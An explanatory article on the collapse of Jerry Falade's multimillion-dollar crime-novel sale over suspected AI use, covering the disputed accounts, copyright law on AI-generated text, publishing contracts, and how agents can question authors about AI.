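# The withdrawn crime novel "Call Me, I'll Hide the Body" and how publishers judge suspected AI writing

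## How the novel was sold and withdrawn

*Call Me, I'll Hide the Body* is an unpublished crime novel by Jerry Falade, a Nigerian graduate student at Southern Methodist University (SMU) in Dallas. In the summer of 2026, fourteen publishers bid for it, and Minotaur, the crime imprint of the American publisher Macmillan, won with an offer of more than two million dollars. On 29 July, Falade's agents withdrew the book, and the deal ended. They told publishers they could no longer establish how he had written it. Falade denies that he used artificial intelligence to write the novel, and nobody has published a finding either way.

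The suspicion concerned language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can write long passages of fluent prose on request. Publishers mostly reject AI-generated text in novels, meaning sentences that a model produced. They have no settled view of AI-assisted writing, in which a person writes the sentences and a model helps with research, planning, criticism or correction. The Wall Street Journal found literary agents who refuse any client who has used AI even for research, others who run manuscripts through detection software, and others who do not ask and hope the matter never comes up, according to an August article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima.

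### How publishers buy a novel

A novelist who wants a large publisher normally needs a literary agent, who offers the manuscript to editors, negotiates the terms and takes a share of the author's earnings. The submission is the period in which editors read the manuscript and bid for it. An imprint, such as Macmillan's Minotaur, is a named line of books with its own editors within a larger company. If several publishers want the same book, the agent can hold an auction. In a two-book deal, the publisher buys the manuscript on offer and a second book, which the author often has yet to write. The advance, the sum reported in headlines, is money the publisher pays before the book goes on sale, usually in instalments, and then recovers from the author's royalties.

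Agents also sell the rights to a book separately by territory and medium. One publisher may buy the American rights, another the British, others the translation rights, and a studio the film or series rights. For example, Publishers Weekly's *Book deals week of November 10 2025* (2025) reports that Vanessa Aguirre, an editor at the imprint Saturday, bought North American rights to Meg Smitherman's novel *Deathsworn* at auction, in a two-book deal, for publication in 2027. Falade's sale took the same form, at a much higher price. Because his agents were selling each set of rights separately, some buyers had already committed when the doubts reached a crisis, and others were still bidding.

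### From first reading to auction

Varani's *Un crime che vale due milioni* (2026) reports that Falade sent in the manuscript unsolicited. Marc Gerald of the American agency Europa Content first read it in June. He told the Bookseller, a British trade magazine, that it was "stunningly good" and that everyone fell in love with it, according to Vanguard's *Nigerian author Jerry Falade loses $2m book deal over AI allegations* (2026).

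According to Arts Lounge NYC, the novel follows Femi Johnson, a man from Lagos who moves to Houston and becomes involved with a drug cartel. Johnson's job is making bodies disappear. In *IP Picks*, a newsletter about books with screen potential, Lewis (2026) relayed a description of the story as a riff on Winston Wolf, the fixer Harvey Keitel plays in *Pulp Fiction*.

Fourteen publishers entered the American auction, which Minotaur won with a two-book offer. It planned to publish the novel in 2028. Sandy Hodgman of Hodgman Literary, who handled foreign sales for Europa Content, drew several six-figure bids in Britain, where HarperCollins won the rights. At the same time, Jason Richman of United Talent Agency (UTA) ran an auction for the television rights, and Falade met dozens of producers and executives, according to *AI Scandal Rocks Publishing World*, the InSneider newsletter article that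 broke the story.

No one has given a public date for the American auction. Gerald first read the book in June and withdrew it on 29 July, less than nine weeks later.

The first recorded doubt came midway through the submission, when an editor told the agents that the novel showed signs of possible AI use, Foster (2026) reported in *Jerry Falade Debut Novel Cancelled After $2m Deal Collapses*. The literary agent who writes as erinniumata said in *The $2.5 Million Question* that the warning came three weeks into the submission and was prompted by the cadence of the prose. Nobody has named the editor. Lewis thought that perhaps only one of the fourteen bidders had raised the matter. The InSneider reported hearing that other readers had also been uneasy, and that some publishers may have attributed the oddities to the author being from abroad.

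The agents then questioned Falade. He told them that he had not used AI to write or edit the book, and Gerald found the explanation "clear and credible". Europa Content chose not to run the manuscript through a detector and continued with the submission. It is not public whether the agents told the other bidders about the editor's concern, or whether Minotaur made its winning offer before or after the agents heard the concern. The answers would help show how much the buyers knew about the risk they were taking.

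### The withdrawal and the first reports

The agents met Falade again on Wednesday 29 July. The agency said parts of his account of how he wrote the book changed during that meeting, and it then cut ties with him. Gerald explained the firm needed to have "total faith" in the work.

That evening Hodgman emailed publishers on Gerald's behalf, calling the manuscript incredible but saying that the agents could not now "authenticate how the manuscript fully evolved" between its first conception and the finished text. The agents wrote that they had vetted the book with Falade for AI during the submission and had trusted his reassurance, but could no longer substantiate it. They apologised to the publishers and left the larger questions about authorship "for another day". The Lagos Review's *International publisher pulls major novel deal over artificial intelligence authorship concerns*, summarising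 the film trade site Deadline, dated the formal withdrawal to 30 July. Both dates may refer to the same email, since a message sent from the United States in the evening reaches Europe after midnight.

The story became public within hours, when Jeff Sneider, the film journalist behind The InSneider, published it on the Wednesday night. He called Falade "Michael" and the book "Crime Novel" because Falade had begged him to leave out his name. Deadline followed with more detail and named Falade, but later removed the name. Lewis noted the removal on 31 July and still withheld the name himself. By 1 August Foster was printing the name, and the Guardian, the New York Post and the Wall Street Journal also identified Falade in their reports. Most of the coverage dates from August, although the sale and the withdrawal were both over by the end of July.

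The screen deal fell through, as the book deal had. UTA and Europa Content stopped representing the project, and Film Stories' *The book deal* reported that the film rights were off the market. The commercial worry behind these decisions was that United States copyright does not protect machine-generated text.

### What the agents say and what Falade says

The agents have publicly claimed less than many headlines suggest. They say that they asked Falade about AI, believed his answer, and later could no longer vouch for it. They have not said that a model wrote the book, nor have they explained which parts of his account changed or what prompted the meeting of 29 July beyond continuing questions about the text. allAfrica's *Tunisie* (2026), an article from the Tunis newspaper La Presse, reports that Gerald also said the decision did not rest on detection software, which he considers unreliable.

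Falade told Sneider on the night of the withdrawal that he was "completely innocent". He said that rumours had started "but no one asked me anything", and that within six hours his agency had dropped him and he had lost his deals. He suspected that a disgruntled agent had started the rumour. He said he had evidence and that anyone could check the metadata, the dates and other details a computer stores with a file. In a statement to the Bookseller, he added that the story, characters, scenes, humour, structure and voice were all his own, and that he had time-stamped drafts, written notes and dated WhatsApp messages to prove it. He has also argued that racial bias explains the suspicion.

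He acknowledged to the Wall Street Journal that he had used AI in one way, running an open-source model on his own computer to discreetly research sensitive subjects such as chemicals that dissolve a human body. He maintains that the model wrote none of the book. He has hired a lawyer and intends to keep seeking a publisher, according to Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations*.

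The two sides disagree most directly about whether anyone asked Falade about AI. Taken literally, his claim that "no one asked me anything" contradicts the agents' account that they questioned him and he reassured them. The accounts are easier to reconcile if he meant the final hours, when the rumours spread and the deals fell away. His statement to the Bookseller fits that reading better, because there he complained of losing his opportunities without "a proper chance to explain my writing process". He could say that after one conversation during the submission and one bad meeting at the end. The six hours also fit, since the agents had had doubts for weeks, while Falade may have learned how serious they were only on the last day. Emails or notes from the first conversation would settle the point, but neither side has released any.

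The word "changed" is also hard to interpret. According to the agents' email, Falade had assured them that he had not used AI "as a resource in the writing or editorial process", but people could reasonably disagree about whether research is part of the writing process. If Falade first told the agents that he had used no AI and mentioned the research model only on 29 July, his account would have changed even if the manuscript contained no machine-written sentences. Nobody has reported that this happened, and the change may have been far more damaging. Because the agents have not disclosed the details, outsiders can infer from their statement that the agents lost confidence in Falade, but can infer very little about the text.

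### The argument from the lost commission

Plagiarism Today, a website on copyright and plagiarism, found it significant that the agents, not the publisher, had withdrawn the book. Agents represent the author and earn money only when the author does. At the usual 15 percent commission, Europa Content was giving up about $300,000 on a $2 million deal, or $360,000 if the price was $2.4 million, plus its share of the British, translation and screen money. Plagiarism Today argued that agents would not give up that much money lightly, so they must have had serious reservations.

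This is fairly good evidence of what the agents believed. They had praised the book without reservation, had a strong financial reason to accept Falade's explanation a second time, and had heard his answers in person.

It is much weaker evidence that AI wrote the novel, because the agents had more at stake than their commission. An agency sells to the same few publishers every year and depends on their trust. Suppose Europa Content expected to keep $300,000 if the sale went through quietly, and to lose $3 million of future business (a figure invented for illustration) if a scandal broke over a book it had vouched for. Withdrawing the book would then be the better choice once the chance of a scandal passed 300,000 / (300,000 + 3,000,000), or about 9 percent. Even a false accusation can cause a scandal, so with an editor already suspicious and rumours going round, the agents could have thought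 that Falade had probably written every word and still have withdrawn the book. Falade made a similar point to Sneider, saying that everyone tries to protect their own reputation when something like this happens.

The $300,000 commission the agents gave up was also uncertain, because the deal might have failed anyway once the rumours reached Minotaur. Even if it had gone through, they would have received the money in stages, some of it perhaps not until publication in 2028.

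Falade makes a similar argument in his own defence. He asked Sneider whether the top publishers in the world would have joined the auction if the book were really AI. The auction is good evidence that experienced editors wanted the novel, but it is little evidence of who or what wrote it unless editors can reliably recognise machine prose when they are not looking for it. Neither side's commercial behaviour is a substitute for examining the drafts.

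### Where the reports conflict

Sources differ on the price, but the safest description is a little over $2 million for two books. The Guardian reported an offer of more than $2 million, a figure that Vanguard and others repeated. Deadline reported $2.4 million for two books, and Lewis, allAfrica and Arts Lounge NYC gave the same amount, which is compatible with the Guardian's figure. The InSneider reported at least $2.5 million and possibly as much as $4 million, but the higher figure appears to come only from that article.

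Accounts also differ on who ended the deal. The best evidence is the email of 29 July, in which the agents withdraw the book. According to some later summaries, Minotaur cancelled the deal. The clearest example is *US Publisher Cancels $2.4 Million Book Deal Over Suspected AI-Generated Content*, an entry in the AI incident database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The entry labels the text as AI-generated, attributes the cancellation to Minotaur and the suspicion to detection tools, and misspells the author's name as "Valade". Arts Lounge NYC also attributed the withdrawal to detection systems, although Gerald said his agency used none. Trade publications did run the manuscript through a detector, which may explain the confusion. Even erinniumata, whose chronology says the agents cut ties, wrote later in the same essay that a publisher had walked away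 from a seven-figure deal.

Minotaur's role is unclear. On the night of the withdrawal, Falade said the publisher was still willing to hear his side, while Sneider understood it was likely to cancel. The Wall Street Journal's August article included statements from Hachette, Penguin Random House and Simon & Schuster about AI or other disputed books, but none from Macmillan. Neither Macmillan nor Minotaur appears to have commented publicly on the case.

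Whether Falade and Minotaur had signed a contract matters because an agent is not a party to it. Agents can take a manuscript off the market and stop representing its author, but only the author and publisher can undo a signed contract. If Falade and Minotaur had not yet signed, the agents' withdrawal was enough to end the sale. Otherwise, one of them must have taken a further step that nobody has described.

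Reports differ on whether Falade had signed a contract. Vanguard and Katsha (2026), in *$2M Book Deal for Black Author Falls Apart Over AI Use Allegations*, described an offer, while Film Stories said the book was set to land a deal. Plagiarism Today described the deal as signed. Falade told Sneider that he had "signed a life-changing contract", and Sneider wrote that Falade would have to return the money, which implies that Minotaur had paid some. The timing leaves some doubt, because Gerald had first read the book only in June, and publishers often take weeks or months to turn an accepted offer into a signed contract. The first instalment normally follows the signature. People in the trade also use "signing a deal" loosely to mean agreeing to one. It is not known whether Falade received any money.

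Sources also disagree about what Falade studies. allAfrica's article of 17 August describes him as a doctoral student in chemistry, and a blog essay of 16 November, SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026), repeats the label. His university's profile page, SMU's *Jerry Falade*, is the better authority, and it lists him in English. It gives 2025 as his year of entry and lists a bachelor's degree from Obafemi Awolowo University in Nigeria and a master's from the Ruhr University Bochum in Germany. His research is on Black masculinity in African American and African diasporan literature, particularly in writers such as Ta-Nehisi Coates and Marlon James. SmarterArticles used the supposed chemistry degree to explain why Falade would ask a model about disposing of bodies, but the plot of his novel already explains that.

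Nearly every reporter called the novel a "debut", which also needs qualifying. On the same SMU page, Falade states that he has written six books under the pen name Nate Halive, including *The Nigerian Prince* and *Lucy Far: The Untold Story of Child Trafficking*. The page does not list their publishers or show how many are novels. *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body* could still be his first crime novel, his first book under his own name, or his first with a large publisher, and the trade might call any of those a debut, but he had already written books when Gerald read his work. He told Sneider that he still had manuscripts from as far back as 2017, before chatbots that write fluent prose were publicly available, so the disputed novel could be compared with his earlier prose.

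### Since August

In the Wall Street Journal's August article, Falade said he had been unable to sleep or eat. Speaking for the agency, Gerald said, "We feel terrible for putting this into the universe". SmarterArticles identified no tribunal, appeal or finding of fact in its mid-November article. Film Stories had raised the possibility in the summer that an independent press might publish the book, but none has announced plans to do so. There is no public sign of a lawsuit, or that anyone outside the dispute has examined the drafts and messages Falade says he kept.

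## What a publisher buys, and what AI-generated text does to it

When a publisher pays two million dollars for a novel, the author usually keeps the copyright and grants the publisher an exclusive licence. This is the sole right to publish the text in named languages, territories and formats, often for as long as the copyright lasts. American law treats such a licence as a transfer of part of the copyright, so the publisher can sue anyone who sells copies without permission. In the United States, nobody owns sentences that a language model composed, so an author cannot grant exclusive rights to them.

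Publishers earn money from books that have no copyright, such as *Pride and Prejudice*, which dozens of them sell. But none would pay a large advance for it, because a rival could bring out a cheaper edition the following week. An advance the size of Minotaur's only makes sense if copyright will prevent rivals from selling the same book for many years.

### The human authorship requirement

Copyright arises automatically in the United States when an author writes something down. The U.S. Copyright Office, which registers claims, holds that the author must be human. Its *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) explains that the Constitution lets Congress protect the writings of "authors", and that in 1884 the Supreme Court defined an author as the person to whom a work owes its origin. In that case, the Court upheld the copyright in a photograph because the photographer had posed the sitter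 and arranged the costume and draperies, and the camera had only recorded his choices.

The closest earlier court case to one about a machine-written novel involved a book whose words supposedly came from spiritual beings. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that copyright covered how humans had selected and arranged the revelations, but not the revelations themselves.

In 2018 Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tested the rule on AI by applying to register an image that he said his software had made on its own. The Copyright Office refused, and he lost in a federal district court in 2023 and on appeal in 2025. The appeal court held that a human being must have authored the work "in the first instance" (Dunning, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *Thaler v. Perlmutter Further Confirms Human Authorship Required for Copyright Protection*).

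Thaler then asked the Supreme Court to take the case. The government pointed out that the Copyright Act measures the length of a copyright by the author's life and gives certain rights to the author's heirs, which makes little sense for a machine (IPWatchdog, *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image*, 2026). Thaler replied that the Act also recognises companies as authors. The Court declined without comment on 2 March 2026 (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). Its refusal leaves the appeal ruling in place but does not endorse the reasoning. That ruling also decides little about novels, because Thaler claimed no creative part in the image, whereas novelists accused of using AI nearly always claim a large part in their books.

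### How far prompting counts as writing

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025) addresses how much a person must contribute to count as the author of AI-generated output. It concludes that prompts, the instructions a user types into a model, do not make the user the author, at least with the technology then available. A prompt conveys ideas, which copyright does not protect, and the model determines how they are expressed.

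The Office compared the user to a client who commissions a sculpture. American courts have held that even detailed suggestions to the sculptor do not make the client an author. The Office also asked Google's Gemini for a picture of a bespectacled cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The prompt specified the lighting and camera style, but Gemini determined the cat's breed, colouring and expression, and added a human hand holding the paper. The same prompt later produced a very different cat. The Office argues that revising a prompt many times does not make the user an author either, because the user is still leaving the outcome to chance and choosing among the results.

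Three law professors, Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag, had argued the opposite to the Office, saying that a person should count as the author of AI output if her instructions are detailed enough for it to reflect her own conception. The Office conceded that better tools might one day give users that much control. Its report gives the agency's reading of the statute, which a court could read differently.

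Jason Allen is asking a court to do so. He used the image generator Midjourney to make a picture that won an art prize at a state fair, retouched it in Photoshop and tried to register copyright in the whole image. The U.S. Copyright Office was willing to register his own changes if he disclaimed the image underneath, but he refused. He sued in federal court in Colorado in September 2024. In August 2025 he compared his use of AI to the use of a camera, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*. In January 2026 the Office replied in its *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* that Allen had described what he wanted and picked his favourite result, and that this is not authorship.

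The case was still pending on 28 May 2026, when the law firm Faegre Drinker discussed it in *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). A victory for Allen would strengthen the copyright claim of a novelist who had steered a model through hundreds of prompts, though a district court's ruling would not bind other courts. If the Office won, the ruling might not fully settle whether prompting can amount to authorship, since judges defer to an agency's findings of fact when substantial evidence supports them.

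### What an applicant must disclose

An author owns the copyright without registering it, but the owner of an American work generally cannot sue for infringement until the Copyright Office has registered or refused the claim. If the Office registers the book within five years of publication, courts presume that the copyright is valid unless the copyist proves otherwise.

Publishers commonly file the copyright application on the author's behalf, so what the author tells the publisher about AI ends up in a federal form. Under the Copyright Office's 2023 guidance, applicants must disclose AI-generated text unless it is *de minimis*, or too slight to matter, such as a short phrase. They describe the human contribution in the "Author Created" field and exclude the AI-generated text under "Material Excluded". They should not list the model as a co-author. Applicants who are unsure can state that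 the work contains AI-generated material, and the Office will contact them. Anyone who left this information out of an earlier application can correct it with a supplementary registration.

Such disclosures do not normally prevent registration. By January 2026 the U.S. Copyright Office had registered thousands of works whose creators had used AI. The disclosures may still be awkward for a publisher, because registration records are public and searchable. A journalist could look up a bestseller and find a note that AI had written one of its chapters.

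If an applicant hides AI-generated text, the Copyright Office can cancel the registration or annotate it to narrow the claim. A court can disregard the registration in an infringement suit if the applicant knowingly gave inaccurate information and the Office would have refused registration had it known. The Copyright Act also provides for a fine of up to $2,500 for knowingly lying about a material fact in an application.

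Both parts of the court's test are open to argument. A publisher deceived by the author could say that it did not know. However, the Supreme Court has held that wilful blindness counts as knowledge, so a publisher that had heard serious doubts about a manuscript and filed without asking about them would have a weaker case. A copyist could argue that the Office would have refused registration, citing Allen, whose application failed because he claimed the whole work. The publisher could reply that the Office would have offered it a registration limited to the human part, as it did Allen.

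### A novel with 9,000 machine-written words

Suppose a novelist writes 81,000 words of a 90,000-word thriller, and a model writes the other 9,000 from prompts that describe what should happen. Copyright still protects her 81,000 words, but the model's 9,000 have no protection on their own. The U.S. Copyright Office states that including AI material in a larger human work does not affect protection for the larger work, and gives the example of a film with AI-generated special effects.

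What a copyist could lawfully take depends on where the 9,000 AI-generated words are. If they make up three whole chapters, he could print those as a pamphlet, though at some risk, because American courts also protect sufficiently distinctive characters and the chapters would include characters the novelist had developed in her own prose. If the words are scattered evenly over 300 pages, each page has about 30 of them among 270 of hers. He could then copy occasional sentences, if he could work out which ones the model had written.

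The novelist may gain some further protection by selecting and arranging the machine-written text. In 2023 the Office protected the human-written text of *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with Midjourney images, and the author's arrangement of words and pictures on each page, but not the individual images. Similar protection for the thriller would help against someone who copied the whole sequence of passages, but not someone who copied one machine-written scene. Choosing the best of five outputs does not earn this protection, and the Office generally will not register an arrangement of only two or three elements.

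Rewriting usually adds more. If the novelist reworks 6,000 of the machine's 9,000 words until the sentences are her own, copyright covers what she contributed, and only about 3,000 words stay unprotected. The law requires some original expression but sets no percentage. The Supreme Court has said that even a slight amount is enough, but correcting only the commas would not meet that standard.

Copyright also depends on whether the novelist or the model writes first. If she writes a scene in the first person and then has a model convert it to the third, her own expression is still perceptible in the result, and the Office accepts that copyright protects that expression. The same 9,000 words could therefore be almost entirely hers or not hers at all. A reader could not tell from the finished book who wrote first, but her drafts could show it.

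Plagiarism Today raised the possibility, which it rightly called extreme, that a publisher might pay millions for a book that anyone could copy. The claim is roughly right for a novel that a model wrote from prompts and a person barely revised, but it is wrong for the thriller, because anyone who reprinted that book would be copying 81,000 protected words. Pirating even a mostly generated novel would be risky. The pirate would have to show a court which parts a machine had written, and the best evidence, the author's chat logs, would be on her computer until a judge ordered her to produce them.

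The more of a book AI generated, the weaker the publisher's exclusive licence. If AI wrote 10 percent of the text, the publisher loses almost nothing it could have sold, but at 90 percent it has exclusive rights only to scattered fragments and perhaps to their arrangement. Falade's agents wrote that they could no longer vouch for how the book evolved. From that alone, a publisher can't tell how much of the text it would have exclusive rights to.

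### British and other foreign rights

HarperCollins had won the British rights to Falade's novel, and British law gives machine-written text more protection. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers works "generated by computer" that have no human author. The legal author is whoever made the arrangements necessary for the work's creation. Protection lasts fifty years from when the work was made, compared with the author's life plus seventy years for ordinary books.

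In the example, the novelist who prompted the model would probably be the legal author of the 9,000 words it generated, although the company behind the model might dispute that. If she finished the book in 2026 and died in 2070, British copyright in her own prose would last until the end of 2140. Copyright in the generated text would last until the end of 2076, and those 50 years would cover the commercial life of nearly any thriller.

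A British publisher could not rely on this provision with much confidence. When the government reviewed it in 2021 and 2022, it found no case applying the provision to AI. British law also requires a literary work to be original, and courts now look for the author's own intellectual creation, which is hard to find in a work that by definition has no human author. The government kept the provision in 2022 because it could not tell whether repeal would do good or harm. It reopened the question in a December 2024 consultation on copyright and AI, which was still under way in January 2025. Repeal would leave British publishers in much the same position as American ones.

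The question comes up again in each country where translation rights are sold, and an agent may be selling a slightly different right in each. South Korea's official guidance resembles the American position. In 2023, however, the Beijing Internet Court recognised the user of an image generator as the author of a picture because he had chosen more than 150 prompts and then adjusted the result.

### The author's promises

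Publishers also protect themselves by contract. The author typically gives warranties, which are promises that she is the sole author, the work is original, she owns the rights she is granting, and the book doesn't infringe anyone else's copyright. She usually also agrees to an indemnity, a promise to cover the publisher's losses if a warranty proves false.

Unaltered AI text puts several of these promises in doubt, even if the contract never mentions AI. The novelist in the example is not the sole author of the 9,000 words in any ordinary sense, and under American law she has no rights in them to grant. A model can also reproduce passages from books it was trained on, so she might unknowingly infringe someone else's copyright. Using a chatbot for research breaks none of these standard promises if she writes the sentences herself, though some newer contracts restrict AI by name.

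The publisher's remedies depend largely on whether it has accepted the manuscript. Most contracts require the author to deliver one that the publisher finds acceptable. Before acceptance, the publisher can reject the book and, depending on the contract's wording, reclaim its payments immediately or from the author's next sale. After acceptance, it normally has to show that the author breached the contract. A serious breach lets the publisher end the contract and recover the advance, but for a minor one a court may award only damages. If the author lied about something important to get the deal, a court may undo the contract.

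Repayment can cost an author more than she received. Suppose a publisher agrees to pay $2 million in four equal instalments and the author has received the first. Her agent has taken 15 percent of the $500,000, or $75,000, and passed on $425,000. If the contract requires her to return the full instalment and the agent keeps the commission, she owes $75,000 more than she received, before tax.

The remedies also differ in how much the publisher has to prove. A publisher that sued to recover an advance would have to persuade a court that the author had more likely than not broken a promise. It would have much more freedom to reject a manuscript under an acceptance clause, although American courts generally expect it to act in good faith. An agent can withdraw a book from sale, as Falade's did, without proving anything.

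### Why film buyers want a clean record

Film and television companies tend to be stricter than publishers about ownership. Before a studio spends tens of millions of dollars on an adaptation, its lawyers assemble the chain of title, the documents that trace every right in the story from the original author to the producer. Distributors ask for it, as do the insurers who cover the production against infringement claims. An unexplained gap in the documents can delay both the insurance and the release.

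*Night of the Living Dead* is the usual cautionary example of lost copyright, and Film Stories mentioned it in its article on Falade. The distributor of George Romero's 1968 horror film left the copyright notice off the prints, which under the law of the time put the whole film in the public domain. Anyone could sell copies, and many companies did, on video and later on DVD.

If a novel had some machine-written passages, the author would lose copyright protection only for those passages. That loss might matter even less for a screen adaptation than for the book, because a studio rarely uses a novel's sentences. It needs the characters, the detailed plot and perhaps some dialogue, and if the novelist invented these and wrote most of the scenes, she can still license them. The studio would also own the copyright in whatever its own writers and crew added. But if a model had devised the story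 as well as the prose, a rival could film much of the same material without paying.

### Whether publishers fear the law or their readers

Film Stories called the collapse of the sale a practical decision, not a moral stand, though its article quoted no buyer saying so. One could argue instead that the legal concerns are a respectable excuse and that publishers really fear angry readers.

Some agents turn away clients who used AI only for research. This suggests that copyright is only part of the explanation, because research doesn't affect the copyright in a book. According to the Copyright Office, neither does brainstorming or outlining with a model, provided the author doesn't copy the output into the book. Agents who ban these uses may be worried about readers, or they may doubt their own ability to tell research from writing and find a total ban easier to enforce.

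The evidence for readers' anger is also thin. Plagiarism Today argued that the perception of AI use now matters more than the reality, which fits how quickly Falade's deals disappeared, but it offered no sales figures. A third motive is lost trust, which was Gerald's own explanation. An agent or publisher might drop an author it believed had misled it, even if the book was legally sound and certain to sell.

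A buyer worried only about copyright could have solved the problem fairly easily by asking for a rewrite. Minotaur did not plan to publish until 2028, which left ample time for a novelist to rewrite 9,000 doubtful words, or even 30,000. Nobody has reported that anyone suggested this to Falade. Since he denies that any sentences were machine-written, there may have been nothing he would agree to rewrite, and the agents may not have known which passages to ask about. But a rewrite would have fixed only the copyright problem, because newspapers could still have reported that a two-million-dollar novel had begun in a chatbot.

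## Asking an author about AI use and checking the drafts

Anyone asking Falade to rewrite the doubtful passages would first have needed to know how and where he had used AI. His agents did question him, but accounts of his answer differ. In their email, his assurance covered only the writing and editing, while Arts Lounge NYC (2026) reported that he said he had used no AI tools at all. A novelist who used a chatbot only for research might honestly give the first assurance but not the second.

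### Why "Did you use AI?" is a poor question

In the question "Did you use AI?", both "use" and "AI" are too broad. Google puts an AI-written summary above many of its search results, so a novelist who checks a Houston bus route may read a model's output without having asked for it. Word processors offer to finish sentences. Most people would not count either as using AI on a novel and would answer no, but a more scrupulous author might answer yes and lose an agent as a result.

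When Sara O'Keefe, of the London agency Andrew Nurnberg Associates, took on Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, who wrote the novel *Wild Horse Country*, she asked on their first call whether O'Connor Mertens had used AI in her work. The author "said categorically that she had not", according to a letter O'Keefe later sent to colleagues, which the publishing newsletter writer Kathleen Schmidt reposted. When a publisher raised doubts, O'Connor Mertens acknowledged using Grammarly for punctuation, grammar and formatting, but denied that a language model had helped to construct her prose. Grammarly began as a grammar checker but now also rewrites and drafts text on request, so knowing that she used it doesn't show how she used it. Her two answers are compatible if she did not think of a grammar checker as AI.

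An agent needs to know what the author used AI to do. A novelist writing a chapter in which a man drives a body across Texas might ask a model how long the drive takes, which is research, or what could go wrong on the way, which is brainstorming. She might have it outline the chapter by arranging the night's events into a sequence of scenes. Once she has written the chapter, the model could criticise its slow middle, correct her grammar, or translate it if she wrote it in Yoruba. She could ask for a tenser version of a paragraph, which is line rewriting. She could also have the model write a passage she is stuck on, such as the description of a truck stop, or the whole chapter.

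Line rewriting causes the most trouble. Suppose an author writes, "He put the bag in the boot and did not look at it again," and the model returns, "The bag went into the boot like any other bag, and he spared it no second glance." The model has kept her event but replaced most of her words. Nobody would care about one such sentence, but if she does this to every paragraph of a 90,000-word novel, the model will have composed most of the sentences in a book she honestly remembers writing. The same happens when an author drafts in another language and uses machine translation.

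### Where current rules draw the line

Authors who self-publish through Amazon's Kindle Direct Publishing have had to report AI-generated text, images and translations since September 2023. The requirement was still in force in November 2026, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026). Amazon counts text as AI-generated if a model created it, even if the author edited it heavily. Authors do not have to report work they wrote themselves and a model then refined or corrected, though the result could look much the same as a model's draft that an author revised.

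Amazon does not show these answers to shoppers. The Week's *When bots write books* (2026) cited a National Bureau of Economic Research study that found AI-generated text in about half the books published in 2025 and sold on Amazon, up from 23 percent in 2023. Outsiders cannot tell how many of those authors reported using AI.

Agents can be much stricter. O'Keefe's agency agreement prohibits clients from using AI in their work "beyond background research". Read literally, this rules out brainstorming, criticism and even Grammarly's comma checker, though O'Keefe's letter objected to a detector's result, not to grammar checking. The agent erinniumata cares about who wrote the sentences. She refuses fiction that an author ran through a model "to punch up the prose", but does not object to grammar tools, research, or talking through a plot hole with a chatbot. She also expects a person to have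 worked hard on the structure, so it is unclear whether she would accept an outline from a model.

| What the model does | Must a self-publisher report it to Amazon? | O'Keefe's agency agreement, read literally | erinniumata's stated position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | No | Allowed | No objection |
| Brainstorming | No | Prohibited | No objection |
| Outlining | No, if the author writes the text | Prohibited | Unclear |
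| Criticism | No | Prohibited | Unclear |
| Grammar correction | No | Prohibited | No objection |
| Translation | Yes | Prohibited | Not addressed |
| Line rewriting | No, if the author wrote the text first | Prohibited | Refused |
| Generated passages | Yes | Prohibited | Refused |
| Generated chapters | Yes | Prohibited | Refused |

The big publishers have explained less. A few months before Falade's auction, Hachette cancelled the American edition of Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* over suspected AI use. Publishers Weekly then asked the Big Five, the largest American trade publishers, how they were handling the matter, and only Penguin Random House replied. Its contracts require "original" work, and it has trained its editors to "set parameters around A.I. use" with individual authors and illustrators. Terms agreed in conversation can suit a book better than a blanket rule, but the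 author then depends on one editor's judgement and on what both of them remember. The contract is a weak fallback, because text generated by a model can be original in the sense that nobody has published it before.

Hachette requires authors to disclose AI use, according to Briefly's *Novel Pulled From Shelves After Author Is Accused of Using AI*, a summary of a Futurism article. Macmillan and HarperCollins, which later won the American and British auctions for Falade's novel, were among the four publishers that did not answer Publishers Weekly.

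The Authors Guild, the main professional body for American writers, offers a model clause that authors can propose for their contracts. It requires the author to disclose any AI-generated text in the manuscript and limits the amount, with a suggested cap of 5 percent, or 4,500 words in a 90,000-word novel. It also bars the publisher from requiring the author to use generative AI or work from AI-generated text. Since January 2025 the Guild has also run a certification scheme called Human Authored, which lets authors put a registered mark on books written by people. It allows minor uses of AI, such as spelling and grammar checkers. The Guild relies on the author's signed promise, so the mark gives buyers no evidence about the drafts.

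A novelist could comply with Amazon's rule and still breach O'Keefe's agreement throughout a book. More authors now move from self-publishing to an agent, and they may not realise that a different standard applies.

### Questions that get usable answers

An agent or editor could replace the single question with six:

1. Which programs with AI features did you use while working on this book, including grammar checkers, translation tools and models on your own computer?
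2. Does the manuscript contain any sentences that a model first produced, even if you changed them later? Which ones?
3. Did you ever give a model your own prose and use the version it returned? How often?
4. Did a model suggest any of the plot, the characters or the order of scenes?
5. Who else has worked on the text, and what have they told you about their own use of AI?
6. What records of the writing do you have, when do they begin, and where do you keep them?

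The question about other people who worked on the manuscript matters because the author may not know whether they used AI. Ballard told the New York Times that a friend who edited *Shy Girl* had used generative AI without her knowledge. Whether or not that happened, an author who sends a manuscript to a freelance editor can get back sentences written by a model and accept them in good faith.

An agent should ask about AI use before offering to represent the author and again just before submission, because the manuscript will have changed in between. A publisher should ask before it makes a binding offer and when the author delivers the final text. In a two-book deal, it should ask separately about the second book, because the author may write it with different tools. The answers should be in writing. If Falade's agents had held written answers in June, they could have compared them with what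 he told them on 29 July, and both sides would now know what had changed.

The agent should also say which answers are acceptable before asking. "We don't mind research or spelling tools, but we need to know about them" is likely to get a fuller reply than a question that sounds like a trap. Jennifer Weltz, who runs the Jean V. Naggar Literary Agency, told Publishers Weekly that she blamed poor communication for what went wrong in the *Shy Girl* affair.

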